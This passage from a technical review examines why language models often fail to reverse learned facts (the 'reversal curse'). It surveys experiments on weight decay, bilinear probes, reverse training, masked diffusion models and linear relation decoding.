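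This inference doesn't depend on "husband" and "wife" being inverses. Huang and colleagues found that five language models also made it with invented links. After a few examples of people who live in Paris and code in Java, the models tended to conclude that Raul also codes in Java. Similarly, a model that had learned "The favourite colour of Alice's husband is red" might conclude that Bob's favourite colour is red. That would show that the model had connected two descriptions of Bob, which is a kind of binding, but not that it could turn one relation into another.

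So the reworded statement supplies part of the reverse pattern, namely the inverse relation together with its answer, and the model supplies the link to Bob. In the published experiment, every tested couple has its own reworded statement in the training data. A stricter experiment would include the reworded statement for only half of the couples and ask the reverse question about the other half, for whom the model had learned just the forward fact and the plain identity statements. Success there would be evidence of an inverse operation that works on new facts.

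Even so, Llama scored 50 percent without ever reading that Bob's wife is Alice, which shows how much can depend on the training examples around a fact. Kim and colleagues obtained far higher scores with surface names, so a model that reads names as tokens need not form two separate representations of the same person.

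## The view that models can learn reversible relations

Kim and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained 27 small language models to test whether reversal failure is inevitable in autoregressive models. Some answered nearly every reverse question about facts missing from their training data, while others with the same design and data did little better than guessing. This is the clearest evidence so far that ordinary next-token training can produce a model that reverses facts.

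They also propose that the successful models work by representing each relation like a matrix that can be read in either direction. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the models succeed.

### A thousand invented families

The researchers invented 1,000 families of ten people, all with the same structure. Two pairs of grandparents each have a son and a daughter. The son of one pair is married to the daughter of the other, and they have a son and a daughter. Eight relations connect these people: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Each family has 36 facts, each written as a bare sentence such as "Ebony Scott Wall son Julian Scott Wall", which means that Ebony's son is Julian.

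For half of the families, the training data contained all 36 facts. For the other half, the researchers left out every father and mother fact, leaving 24 per family. They then tested the models on the 6,000 missing facts, including who Julian's mother is. The training data included the fact that Ebony's son is Julian, as well as 500 complete families from which the models could learn how parents and children correspond.

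Each family was described in a single document, and the researchers shuffled its sentences into 1,000 different orders. The models trained on all of these versions 20 times, so every fact appeared about 20,000 times. The models were standard transformers with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters, trained from scratch.

### Weight decay and chance

The 27 models differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights, and in the strength of weight decay. There were three runs at each of nine strengths, from 0 to 6. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

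new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight + the usual correction.

Here η is again the step size, or learning rate, and λ is the strength of the decay. At the highest learning rate in this experiment, 0.0003, a decay strength of 1 removes 0.03 percent of each weight per step. A weight that training no longer reinforced would lose half its size in about 2,300 steps, or about 23,000 steps at a strength of 0.1.

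All nine runs with a strength below 1 failed on the missing parents. At strengths of 1 or more, some runs scored close to 100 percent and others still failed. The researchers studied one failing model more closely, and it scored under 40 percent. That is hardly better than guessing, because the surname in the question identifies the family, and each family has only three mothers and three fathers.

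All 27 models learned their training facts perfectly, so weight decay affected which of the many possible solutions a model reached, not whether it could fit the data. A model can memorise each fact separately or store a family in a more compact form from which several facts follow. Memorising the facts separately takes more total weight, so weight decay favours the compact form.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) make this argument more exact in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. Attention layers multiply pairs of weight matrices. In the simplest case, two weights a and b must multiply to a given number p. Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty of (a² + b²)/2, which has a minimum of |p| when a and b are equal in size. For whole matrices, the same reasoning leads to the nuclear norm, the quantity that makes gradient descent fill in the missing reverse block in the proof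 by Ma and colleagues. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that weight decay lowers the rank of these products, so they contain fewer independent patterns. Kim and colleagues didn't measure rank in their models, so this remains a plausible explanation of why decay helped.

This doesn't explain why two runs at the same strength can end so differently. Both solutions fit the training data, and the random seed may decide which one a model reaches first. Other small transformers are also unpredictable. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes models that learned a type of arithmetic with a weight decay of 1. In the main run, accuracy on new problems eventually fell back to 46 percent. One or two of four further runs also collapsed late in training, while the others kept or recovered their accuracy. Three runs per strength are therefore too few to estimate how often Kim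 and colleagues' method works. Longer training might also have made some failing models succeed or some successful ones fail.

More decay isn't always better. In the Llama experiment by Ma and colleagues, reverse accuracy peaked at a decay strength of 0.30 and fell to 33 percent at 0.45.

### Three probes

Kim and colleagues examined how the successful models differed internally by fitting three kinds of probe to every layer's hidden state at the last token of each person's name. Each hidden state is a vector of 896 numbers. In the formulas below, s and o are the vectors for the subject and the object.

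| Probe | Formula | What a good fit would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | o′ ≈ W s + b, where o′ is the final-layer state just before the model writes the object's name | A one-way route from reading the subject to producing the object |
| Translational | s + v ≈ o | A constant shift, as in TransE |
| Bilinear | sᵀ M o ≈ 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones | A relation matrix, as in RESCAL |

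The researchers calculated the linear probe's W instead of training it. They measured how much each entry of the final state changes when each entry of the subject's state changes, averaged this over ten examples, and scaled the result up because such averages tend to be too small. Using up to 500 examples didn't improve the probe. For the translational probe, v is the average difference between the object's vector and the subject's.

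The researchers fitted the bilinear probe by finding the matrix M that came closest to the right score for every pair among 1,250 people, with a penalty on large entries. These people came from 125 complete families, and they tested all three probes on 125 other complete families. A probe that used the family and the relation but not the subject would be right a third of the time.

In the successful model, the bilinear probe rose sharply in the middle layers and peaked above 95 percent somewhere in layers 6 to 9. The other two probes stayed around or below the one-third baseline. In the failing model, no probe detected coherent structure in any layer.

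The results for individual relations are more mixed. In the successful models, the translational probe worked for "husband" and "wife" but failed for the other six relations. Failure is expected for "father" and "mother" because, as with TransE, a single shift from children to their father would put a brother and sister at the same point. But this can't be the whole reason, because "brother" and "sister" each link one person to exactly one other in these families, just as "husband" and "wife" do.

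A few of the failing models had a usable linear map for some relations in the later layers, which the successful models lacked. This fits the idea that the failing models had learned separate one-way lookups. They could answer every question about their training facts without any bilinear structure, so forward recall doesn't require it.

The bilinear probe has about 803,000 parameters per relation, compared with 896 for the translational probe. This extra flexibility alone doesn't explain its success, because it had to work on new families and the same probe failed on the other model.

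### Transposing and multiplying the matrices

The researchers then tested whether the fitted matrices behave like relations. They transposed the matrix for "husband" and used it to find wives, and did the same for "wife", "brother" and "sister". The transposed matrices were highly accurate in the successful model, with a peak in the same middle layers, but not in the failing model. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the successful model's relations can be inverted.

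However, the way they fitted the matrices makes this result almost automatic. Let A be the table of people's vectors, with one row per person, and let X be a table with a 1 wherever the relation holds and a 0 elsewhere. With a penalty of strength c, the fitted matrix M is the only solution of

AᵀA M AᵀA + c M = AᵀX A.

Transposing both sides gives

AᵀA Mᵀ AᵀA + c Mᵀ = AᵀXᵀ A,

which is the same equation for the relation with table Xᵀ. In these families, the table for "wife" is exactly the transpose of the table for "husband", because every husband has a wife in the data. The same is true of "brother" and "sister", because every pair of siblings consists of one of each. The fitted matrix for "wife" is therefore the transpose of the fitted matrix for "husband", whatever the language model has learned, as long as both use the same penalty. If the probe works for wives, the flipped husband matrix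 will too. The transpose test repeats the result of the bilinear probe and adds no independent evidence about inverses.

The product test is more informative. A person's father is the husband of that person's mother, so multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give a matrix that finds fathers. A small example shows why. Suppose Tom's mother is Mary, her husband is Bob, and the three have orthogonal vectors of length 1. The two matrices are then Tom Maryᵀ and Mary Bobᵀ, and their product is

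Tom Maryᵀ Mary Bobᵀ = Tom × 1 × Bobᵀ = Tom Bobᵀ,

which is the matrix for "Tom's father is Bob". Mary drops out because her vector multiplied by itself gives 1. If her vector overlapped strongly with those of other people, the product could also pick up their husbands. Nothing in the fitting procedure rules that out, so this test can fail even when each matrix works by itself.

The researchers tried four such products, for father, mother, son and daughter. All did well in the successful model and poorly in the failing one. The successful model's vectors for people are therefore arranged so that relations can be chained.

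### What the probes leave open

The probing experiment used only complete families, whose father and mother facts were both in the model's training data. A better test would fit the matrix for "mother" on complete families and apply it to the incomplete ones. If the matrix recovered Ebony from Julian's vector, that would link the bilinear structure to facts the model had to infer.

The bilinear probe also takes both people's vectors as input. It shows that the vectors contain enough information to recognise a mother and her son as a pair, but not that the model uses this information to get from Julian to Ebony's name. Researchers could test this by replacing the part of Julian's hidden state that the "mother" matrix depends on with the same part from another child, and seeing whether the model then names the other child's mother. Kim and colleagues edited facts by changing weights, but they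 didn't intervene on the bilinear structure itself. They suspect that certain attention heads implement it, since attention also compares two vectors through a matrix, and they suggest intervening on these heads in future work.

Caution is especially reasonable because a bilinear probe can score well on a model that seems to work differently. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), such a probe reached 81.1 percent accuracy on a model's entity vectors, although the paper attributes the model's analogies mainly to a constant shift.

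### How much the families give away

The test has three features that could make reversal easier than it is for ordinary facts.

The most obvious clue is the surname. The prompt "Julian Scott Wall mother" identifies the family, and only three women in that family are mothers. A model could check which of the three has a son named Julian, using only forward facts. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name doesn't narrow the search for her son in the same way. The surname alone can't explain scores near 100 percent, but it may reduce the search to a few candidates.

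The identical family trees may matter even more. The fitted matrices worked on families that the researchers hadn't used to fit them, so the vectors of people in different families must have a common format. Each vector may record a person's family and their place in the tree. Every family has the same ten places, arranged in the same way, so once the model has identified Julian's place and Ebony's, it can answer any question about the two from one fixed table. This solution is compact, so weight decay would favour it. It would also produce high bilinear scores, because the matrix for "mother" would only have to check that two people belong to the same family and have the right pair of places.

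A model like this would have generalised, and it could recall a fact starting from either person. But it might not be able to reverse a fact about two people if it knew nothing about their other relatives. Families with stepfathers or three daughters would help to test this, but Kim and colleagues didn't include any.

The third feature is that other facts also point to the missing parent. Julian's mother, Ebony, is the woman whose son is Julian, but she is also the woman whose daughter is Julian's sister, and the wife of the man whose son is Julian. These extra relations give the model more evidence for the answer, but combining them doesn't avoid reversal, because the incomplete families contain no fact that leads from a child to a parent. Every route from Julian to Ebony uses a "son" or "daughter" fact backwards at some point.

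### Why other studies found almost no reversal

Several other studies gave models many examples of facts in both directions and still found that they couldn't reverse the rest.

| Training data | Facts also given in reverse | Weight decay | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families (Kim and colleagues) | Those of the 500 complete families | 0 to 0.5 | Low in all 9 runs |
| Families (Kim and colleagues) | Those of the 500 complete families | 1 to 6 | Close to 100% in some of the 18 runs |
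| Simple reversals (Lampinen and colleagues) | 19,800 of 20,000 | None listed | Near 0% |
| Pairs of people (*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*) | Most | 0.1 | Far below forward accuracy |

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* repeated the simple-reversal experiment, and models trained on next-token prediction also scored close to zero. The results were much the same when Gemma-3 4B, a pretrained model from Google, was finetuned on invented celebrities and on comparisons between nonsense words.

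The number of two-way examples can't explain why Kim and colleagues succeeded, because they gave the reverse for only half of their families, while the simple-reversal data had it for 99 percent of the facts. The other models also learned what an inverse is. In "Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures", models that had read only "A is the father of B" could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95 percent of the time under good training conditions. That question uses the inverse word but still starts from A. Accuracy dropped sharply when the questions started from B.

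Weight decay is the most obvious difference. The other studies used little or none, and Kim and colleagues' models all failed at those levels. The effect of weight decay at each step depends on its strength multiplied by the learning rate. The study of pairs of people used twice the learning rate, so its decay of 0.1 was equivalent to 0.2 in the family experiment, which is still well below 1.

But strong decay isn't always necessary or sufficient. The Llama model that Ma and colleagues finetuned did best at a strength of only 0.30, though identity statements in its training data helped. Some of Kim and colleagues' models failed at strengths of 1 or more.

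The connections between facts probably matter too. In the simple-reversal data, each relation links an entity to one other entity, apparently without regard to the other relations, so knowing 19 facts about an entity doesn't help predict the twentieth. Lampinen and colleagues also trained models from scratch on a hierarchy of categories and gave them reverse questions with 64 possible answers. Ordinary models did fairly well when related facts gave strong hints, but they did worse when the researchers weakened the hints by taking the wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy.

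The studies also differ in the order of names within a document. The one-way lookup explanation of reversal failure depends on the model never having to predict the first name after reading the second. In a shuffled family document, Ebony's name comes after Julian's about as often as before it, because both appear in several sentences. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting "Ebony" in text that already mentions Julian, even though no sentence calls her his mother. In the study of pairs of people, the researchers also shuffled the sentences, but they drew the names for each fact independently. When a test fact named A before B, nothing else in the paragraph connected the two in the opposite order.

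These features of the data are not enough, even together, because the family models trained with weak decay had all of them and still failed. The most likely explanation is that strong decay pushes a model towards a compact solution, which the families allow and the random pairs in the other studies don't. Researchers could test this by training a model on the simple-reversal data with a weight decay between 1 and 6, or by keeping the families and the strong decay but giving every person an unrelated surname.

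### From small models to large ones

Large language models, by contrast, see many facts only a few times and in varied text, rather than 20,000 times in the same words. Weight decay also seems to push their attention matrices toward low rank much less strongly, and that push may have helped here. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that default weight decay leaves these matrices close to full rank. Even at a strength of 1, one of the two matrix products that Kobayashi and colleagues studied stays close to full rank.

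Increasing the weight decay could make a language model worse overall. Kobayashi and colleagues found that forcing these products to a low rank can have this effect, and they saw advantages in setting weight decay for the attention layers separately from the rest of the model.

Kim and colleagues didn't look for bilinear structure in large pretrained models. They say it is an open question whether these models have it, and they think the models are unlikely to store all their knowledge in the same way.

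## Whether training in both directions yields one fact or two

Reversal failure mostly disappears when a model is trained to predict Tom from Mary as well as Mary from Tom. This is good evidence that training in only one direction causes the failure. It is weaker evidence about what the model has stored, because a model with two separate lookups would pass the same tests as a model with one fact it can use in both directions.

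### The order of prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the failure to the way a language model calculates the probability of a text. For a text of two tokens, there are two ways to do this:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂).

A factorization expresses the probability of a text as a product of predictions, one per token. A text of five tokens has 120 factorizations, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. By the rules of probability, all of them should give the same result, but next-token training improves only the left-to-right one. Kitouni and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the factorization curse.

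Their remedy is to train on many orders at once. In uniform-rate masking, training hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts these from the rest. They compared this with other methods on made-up pairs of two-token names:

| Training method | Forward accuracy | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with extra copies of the text reversed token by token | 100% | 0% |
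| Masking a fixed share of tokens | 21% | 22% |
| Masking a random share of tokens | 100% | 100% |

Token-by-token reversal fails because it also reverses the names, so the model learns to write "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Masking a fixed share of tokens, at the common rate of 15 percent, hides all of a three-token name only about once in 300 passes. Otherwise, the model can use the visible part of the name to guess any hidden part.

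The gains were smaller on real text. In models with 100 million parameters trained on Wikipedia passages, masking a random share of the text raised reverse accuracy from 4.3 to 7.9 percent, while forward accuracy fell from 14 to 11 percent. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next token, and Kitouni and colleagues found that reverse answers kept improving long after forward ones were perfect.

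The argument also has a gap, because the two products in the formula describe the same text, whereas a fact and its reverse are different strings of tokens. A model that can fill the blank in "___'s mother is Mary" has learned to infer Tom from Mary, but it may not be able to do so when Mary's name comes first.

### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. They trained models on every passage both forwards and backwards. In the most careful version, an automatic tool finds the names and keeps the words inside them in order. A version that needs less computation cuts the passage into random segments and reverses their order.

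In a test with made-up five-word names, models scored zero on reverse questions after ordinary training and 2 percent after training with word-by-word reversal. Reversing the text but keeping each name whole raised the score to 100 percent. Reversing the order of random segments of up to five words also gave 100 percent, but segments of up to three words gave only 79 percent because they always split the names.

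The method also worked on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. For people whose name came before their description in training, random-segment reversal raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy in the opposite direction from 0 to 99 percent. For people whose description came first, accuracy rose from 4 to 70 percent. Reversing text during pretraining had a much smaller effect on real facts. Given a celebrity's parent, a 1.4-billion-parameter model named the celebrity 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for a model trained on normal text with the same computing power.

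A backwards copy of "Tom's mother is Mary" has Mary before Tom, so ordinary next-token training on it directly teaches a model to recall Tom from Mary. None of these models therefore had to work out the reverse of a fact.

An experiment with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies shows how different the two lookups can be. After training on reversed text that kept names whole, a model could give a person's full name from all six attributes 99 percent of the time. Given only the birth date, it scored zero, although it could still give the birth date from the name. In the reversed text, the name comes after all six attributes, and the model had learned to retrieve it only from all of them together. Shared birthdays can't explain the zero, because Kitouni and colleagues recovered 68 percent of names from birth dates in a smaller set of similar biographies. The model also scored 0.3 percent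 when asked for the last name alone. It seems to have needed to start from the beginning of the name, as with the birth dates in the original experiment.

Training on reversed text can also make a model lose track of direction. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three names, A to B to C, by asking which name comes before B and which comes after. When the reversed copies in the training text were unmarked, the model was right only about half the time and gave the name on the wrong side of B in 44 percent of cases. This is the undirected link described at the start of the report. Adding markers around the reversed copies raised accuracy to 100 percent in both directions.

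### Word order or a missing inverse

A model might also fail to reverse "Tom's mother is Mary" because it doesn't know how "mother" relates to "child". Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated this explanation from word order in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*. They trained four Llama-7B models on sentences about 1,513 real celebrities and their parents, using a different sentence form for each model.

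Accuracy depended much more on the order of the names in the training sentences than on the relation word. The model trained on sentences like "Tom's mother is Mary" scored 92 percent on "Whose child is Tom?", which changes the relation word but still gives Tom's name and asks for Mary's. It scored only 6 percent on "Who is Mary's child?", which gives Mary's name and asks for Tom's. The model trained on sentences like "Mary's child is Tom" scored 99 percent on "Mary is whose mother?" and 1 percent on "Who is Tom's mother?"

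*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reaches the same conclusion from symmetric relations such as friendship, which use the same word in both directions. Reverse accuracy was about as poor for friends as for fathers and sons, so a missing inverse relation can't be the reason for the failure.

The same models did not show this reversal failure with jobs. Their forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical, because the training text contained both "chef is the job of Ann" and "Ann's job is chef". The order of the training text explains reversal failure better than the paper's explanation, left-to-right decoding, because the models also wrote their answers from left to right when they answered questions about jobs.

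The result for jobs doesn't show that the models stored each job as a single fact. The researchers chose the wording at random for every version of a paragraph, so the same person's job would normally have appeared in both orders. The models could therefore have produced the result with two separate lookups, one for each order.

### A model learns the directions it has to predict

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* examines what changes inside a model when training fixes the reversal problem. It uses four sets of facts described earlier: the simple reversals, the comparisons between nonsense words, the invented celebrities and the hierarchy of categories. Most or many of the facts appeared in both directions, to show that the relations were reversible, but the test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

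They compared next-token training with two methods that hide words. One was masked language modelling, in which a model that can attend in both directions fills in the blanks. The other, for autoregressive models, puts a copy of the text with blanks before the complete text:

___'s mother is Mary. Tom's mother is Mary.

The model predicts the second sentence from left to right, so it has to produce "Tom" after having seen "Mary".

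Models trained on next-token prediction scored close to zero when tested in reverse. The table shows the other results, including those from an experiment in which training never hid the original subject ("Tom" in this example).

| Facts | Masked language model | Autoregressive model with masked copies | Either method, subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
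| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The researchers left the hierarchy out of the last experiment because it wasn't well defined there. The two middle columns don't compare the methods fairly on the language-based facts, because one model was BERT, with 340 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-3, with 4 billion. BERT's score does show that masking a fixed 15 percent of tokens can work, although Kitouni and colleagues got poor results with it.

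The last column shows the most important result. The autoregressive model still had to predict "Tom" in the second sentence, but it could copy the name from the first, so it never had to infer the name from "Mary" and didn't learn to. Training on many other facts in both directions didn't help.

A further experiment on masked language models shows again that learning to predict one name doesn't teach a model to predict the other. Training hid "Tom" and the relation in sentences like "Tom's mother is Mary", but never "Mary". The models then scored zero on the forward question, which asks for Tom's mother, even though they had read her name in every such sentence.

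The successful models had learned the direction of the relations as well as how to get from one name to the other. If they had learned only that the two names belong together, they would also have completed "Mary's mother is ___" with "Tom", which is false. The researchers tried the equivalent for the simple reversals and the nonsense comparisons, and the models never made this mistake.

### Comparing a fact with its reverse

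The researchers then looked for signs that the two directions share a representation. For 20 facts, they recorded the activity inside the MLP blocks at the point where the model gives its answer. They compared the activity for the forward and reverse questions using cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in similar directions.

The forward and reverse vectors were far apart in both kinds of model. In the masked language model, a fact's forward vector was about as far from its reverse vector as from the vector of an unrelated fact. As a baseline, vectors for the same fact with its answer hidden and with it visible were much closer together.

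This is weak evidence for two separate facts. The forward question has to produce "Mary" and the reverse question "Tom", so the vectors should differ even if both answers come from the same stored relation. In the earlier RESCAL example, one matrix M represents "parent of". Starting from Mary's vector gives (−1, 6), and starting from Tom's gives

M Tom = (0×1 + 3×2, −1×1 + 0×2) = (6, −1).

These two vectors are about 109 degrees apart, although they come from the same matrix.

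The vectors for the two directions could also be far apart but related by a consistent transformation. To test this, the researchers subtracted the vector for each reversed fact from the vector for the forward fact. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. If reversing a fact always shifted its vector in the same way, as in TransE, the probe should distinguish them easily.

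The choice of separate facts matters. A fact and its reverse involve the same people, so a probe might tell them from an unrelated pair just by detecting a shared person. The researchers therefore used three kinds of comparison:

- two facts with the same subject, such as Tom's mother and Tom's employer
- two facts with the same relation, such as Tom's mother and Ben's mother
- two unrelated facts

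For the autoregressive model with masked copies, the probe couldn't distinguish true reversals from unrelated pairs or from pairs with the same relation. For the masked language model, the probe mainly confused reversals with pairs that shared a subject. Neither model had a recognisable "reverse this fact" direction. The researchers conclude that both models probably store the forward and reverse forms of a fact as separate entries.

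They acknowledge that their probe can't rule out a nonlinear transformation, one that bends the space instead of shifting, turning or stretching it. The probe could also miss some linear transformations. Suppose that reversing a fact always changed its vector from f to −f. The difference between the two vectors would be 2f, so the differences would point in as many directions as the facts' original vectors. The probe could then perform at chance even though a single rule produced every reversal. A better test would be to learn the transformation from some facts and then use it to produce reverse answers for others.

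### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models are trained on much the same task as models trained with uniform-rate masking, and they usually reverse facts better than autoregressive models. Jeon and colleagues explain how learning to fill in "___'s mother is Mary" can help a model complete "Mary's son is ___", which the factorization argument does not explain.

Their proof concerns a model with one attention layer. The score for "Tom" in the blank is a sum over the visible tokens:

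score(Tom) = a₁ Y(Tom, Mary) + a₂ Y(Tom, "mother") + ...

Y(Tom, Mary) is a stored number representing how strongly the presence of "Mary" favours "Tom". The attention weight a₁ determines how much this number contributes to the prediction at the blank. Many current models use positions only to calculate attention, so Y(Tom, Mary) stays the same wherever Mary's name appears.

A training step on "___'s mother is Mary" raises Y(Tom, Mary) by

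η a (1 − p),

where η is the step size, a is the attention to "Mary" and p is the current probability of "Tom". With η = 1, a = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the increase is 0.45. If the blank in "Mary's son is ___" gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.4, its score for "Tom" rises by 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, although the model has never seen that sentence.

Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on sequences of ten tokens, with each pair of names in only one order. An autoregressive model scored zero in reverse. The masked diffusion model's score depended on how it represented position:

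| How the model represents position | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a position vector to each token's vector | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotates the vectors used for attention (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Adds a bias for distance to the attention scores (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

This fits the theory well. Adding position to the token vector makes the stored evidence depend on where the name appears. RoPE avoids this, but changing the order still disturbs attention. The disturbance is smaller with ALiBi.

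The two sentences share the step from Mary to Tom, but this does not prove that the model learned one shared fact. The step from Tom to Mary uses Y(Mary, Tom), a different number in the same table, and training raises it only when "Mary" is the hidden name. A masked diffusion model learns both steps because training sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other. In this one-layer model, setting either number to zero would leave the other unchanged. The theory therefore describes two lookups learned from one sentence, and explains why reverse accuracy falls to zero when training never hides "Tom".

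Another weakness of the one-layer model is that Y(Tom, Mary) raises the score of "Tom" whatever the relation, so it would do so even in "Mary's mother is ___". Jeon and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover how models learn the meaning of an inverse relation or when models wrongly reverse facts.

### How LLaDA looks up a fact

In LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer combines the visible name with the words for the relation, and MLP blocks then look up the fact. To measure these steps, Guo and colleagues hid both names in a sentence, then restored parts of the model's activity from a run in which only the object was hidden. Restoring the first attention layer's output at the subject recovered 24 percent of the lost probability of the correct answer, restoring the next eight MLP blocks recovered 78 percent, and restoring both recovered 94 percent.

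The researchers tested which words matter to the first attention layer by limiting what the subject's tokens could attend to. Attending only to the words for the relation preserved 84 percent of the layer's effect. Attending only to other tokens in the subject's name preserved 21 percent, and only to the blank, none.

Either name can play this role, so the combination depends on the question. In "Tom's mother is ___", LLaDA looks up a combination of "Tom" and "mother". In "___'s mother is Mary", it looks up a combination of "Mary" and "mother", and in "Mary's son is ___" it looks up a third. Another diffusion model, Dream-7B, showed the same pattern.

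The two directions therefore use different keys, although the same MLP blocks process both. When Guo and colleagues edited LLaDA using only the forward form of each fact, its accuracy on reverse questions rose only from 22.4 to 22.5 percent. This is easier to explain if each key has its own entry than if both lead to one shared record.

### Reversal failures that remain

Diffusion models still answer many reverse questions incorrectly. Jeon and colleagues finetuned LLaDA to name people's parents, and it scored 88 percent forward and 44 percent in reverse. On T-REx, a set of more general facts, it scored 92 and 82 percent. Dream, another diffusion model, had a larger gap on T-REx, with 83 and 35 percent, perhaps because its developers built it from an autoregressive model. Qwen-3.5 4B, an autoregressive model from 2026, scored 100 percent forward on both tasks and no more than 1 percent in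 reverse.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffER* that wording can matter as much as direction. They finetuned LLaDA on 1,513 celebrities and their parents, using one of four question forms in each run, and then tested all four. The table uses Tom and Mary as the example and rounds the scores.

| Question in training | "Who is Tom's parent?" | "Whose child is Tom?" | "Whose parent is Mary?" | "Who is Mary's child?" |
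|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom's parent is whom?" | 92% | 24% | 25% | 47% |
| "Tom is whose child?" | 6% | 83% | 13% | 0% |
| "Mary is whose parent?" | 10% | 14% | 83% | 20% |
| "Mary's child is whom?" | 48% | 1% | 12% | 95% |

In the first row, changing the relation word lowered LLaDA's score by 68 points, even though the question still started from Tom. The same change barely lowered Llama's score. One would expect this difference if LLaDA's key includes the wording of the relation and Llama's key is mostly the name.

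The scores of 47 and 48 percent both involve questions with the same structure, such as "Tom's parent" and "Mary's child". The model may partly have learned to answer such questions with whoever is paired with the person named. None of the four questions is about Mary's own parent, so the test can't detect this mistake.

Wording mattered much less for companies and their chief executives. LLaDA scored 84 percent on the trained form of the question and 78 percent when the question used a different relation word, but under 1 percent in reverse. He and colleagues attribute the low reverse score to an imbalance in the data. Their training method may also contribute, because its longest stage, 50 passes through the questions, hid only the answers, so the model never had to predict the name in the question. But that can't explain why the model did so much better on parents and children.

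He et al. propose that the remaining failures have three causes. The model breaks names into pieces, the data states relations more often in one direction than the other, and the training text rarely connects a relation to its inverse. Their remedy hides whole names rather than pieces of them, adds reversed statements for 200 pairs, and trains the model to name the inverse relation. It raised the score on "Who is Mary's child?" from 46.7 to 49.8 percent, a gain of about 47 correct answers. On one reverse question about companies, the gain was about 40. Both gains are smaller than the number of pairs the model was trained on in reverse, so there is little sign that it learned to reverse the others.

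### What would show one shared fact

A convincing experiment would teach a model a new fact in one direction only. Training could include thousands of other facts in both directions, but for Tom and his mother Mary, it would hide only "Mary" for the model to predict. If the model then named Tom as Mary's son, and did so for many such pairs, it would have to be using what it learned in the forward direction. The masked models tested so far score zero under these conditions. The family models in the previous section come closest, but relatives and surnames give them extra clues.

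Damaging a stored fact would be a more direct test. Researchers could use only the forward question, "Who is Tom's mother?", to find and weaken the weights that produce the answer "Mary", until the model could no longer give it. If the model stores one shared fact, it should then also fail to name Tom as Mary's son, and weakening the weights found with the reverse question should also remove the forward answer. If it stores two facts, researchers should be able to remove either one and keep the other.

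Other facts about Tom and Mary, such as his employer and her birthplace, would have to survive. Otherwise, the damage might have affected the model's general knowledge of one of them, which would ruin both answers even if the model had stored them separately.

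## What the activations of pretrained models show about argument order

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained or finetuned on facts they chose. Researchers have also examined the hidden states that ordinary pretrained models compute for names and words. The results mainly concern order sensitivity, meaning whether those states distinguish "Mary is a parent of Tom" from "Tom is a parent of Mary".

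### A map from the subject to the answer

The best-known method dates from 2023. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula could replace most of what a model computes between reading a subject and naming the object. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the end of the name in a middle layer. Let o be the final-layer state from which the model produces "trumpet". The formula is

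o ≈ β W s + b.

The same matrix W and constant vector b have to work for every musician, and the number β corrects the scale. The researchers calculated W from eight examples, much as Kim and colleagues later did for their linear probe.

The formula was tested on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, by counting how often it produced the same first token as the full model. It did so for most subjects in 48 percent of the relations. For companies and their chief executives, it matched at most 6 percent of the model's answers, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Most of the relations on which the formula did worst have names of people or companies as answers.

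This method can't reveal whether a model can use a relation in reverse, because the map always starts at the subject and ends at the state that produces the object's name. Hernandez and colleagues did use the inverse of W, but for a different purpose. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output state o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and calculated a new state for Davis:

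new s = s + W⁻¹(o′ − o).

For almost all relations, this kind of edit succeeded more often than the formula matched the model's answers. However, the calculation yields an altered state for Miles Davis, not the name of someone who plays the guitar. The researchers also inverted the formula themselves, so the edit's success doesn't show that the model ever computes anything similar.

A relation with many subjects per object has no exact inverse. If Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong lead to the same output for "trumpet", then W s₁ = W s₂, and no calculation can recover which man was the subject from that output alone.

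### Broad properties instead of relations

Later work has changed how researchers interpret these maps. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested the map for each relation on the subjects of all the others. Many of the maps worked on other relations' subjects, which should not happen if each map encoded one specific relation. For example, three maps gave the gender that the model associates with an occupation, a personal characteristic or a university degree. Each was right about 65 percent of the time on any of the three kinds of subject, and the map for occupations did better on characteristics than the map for characteristics did.

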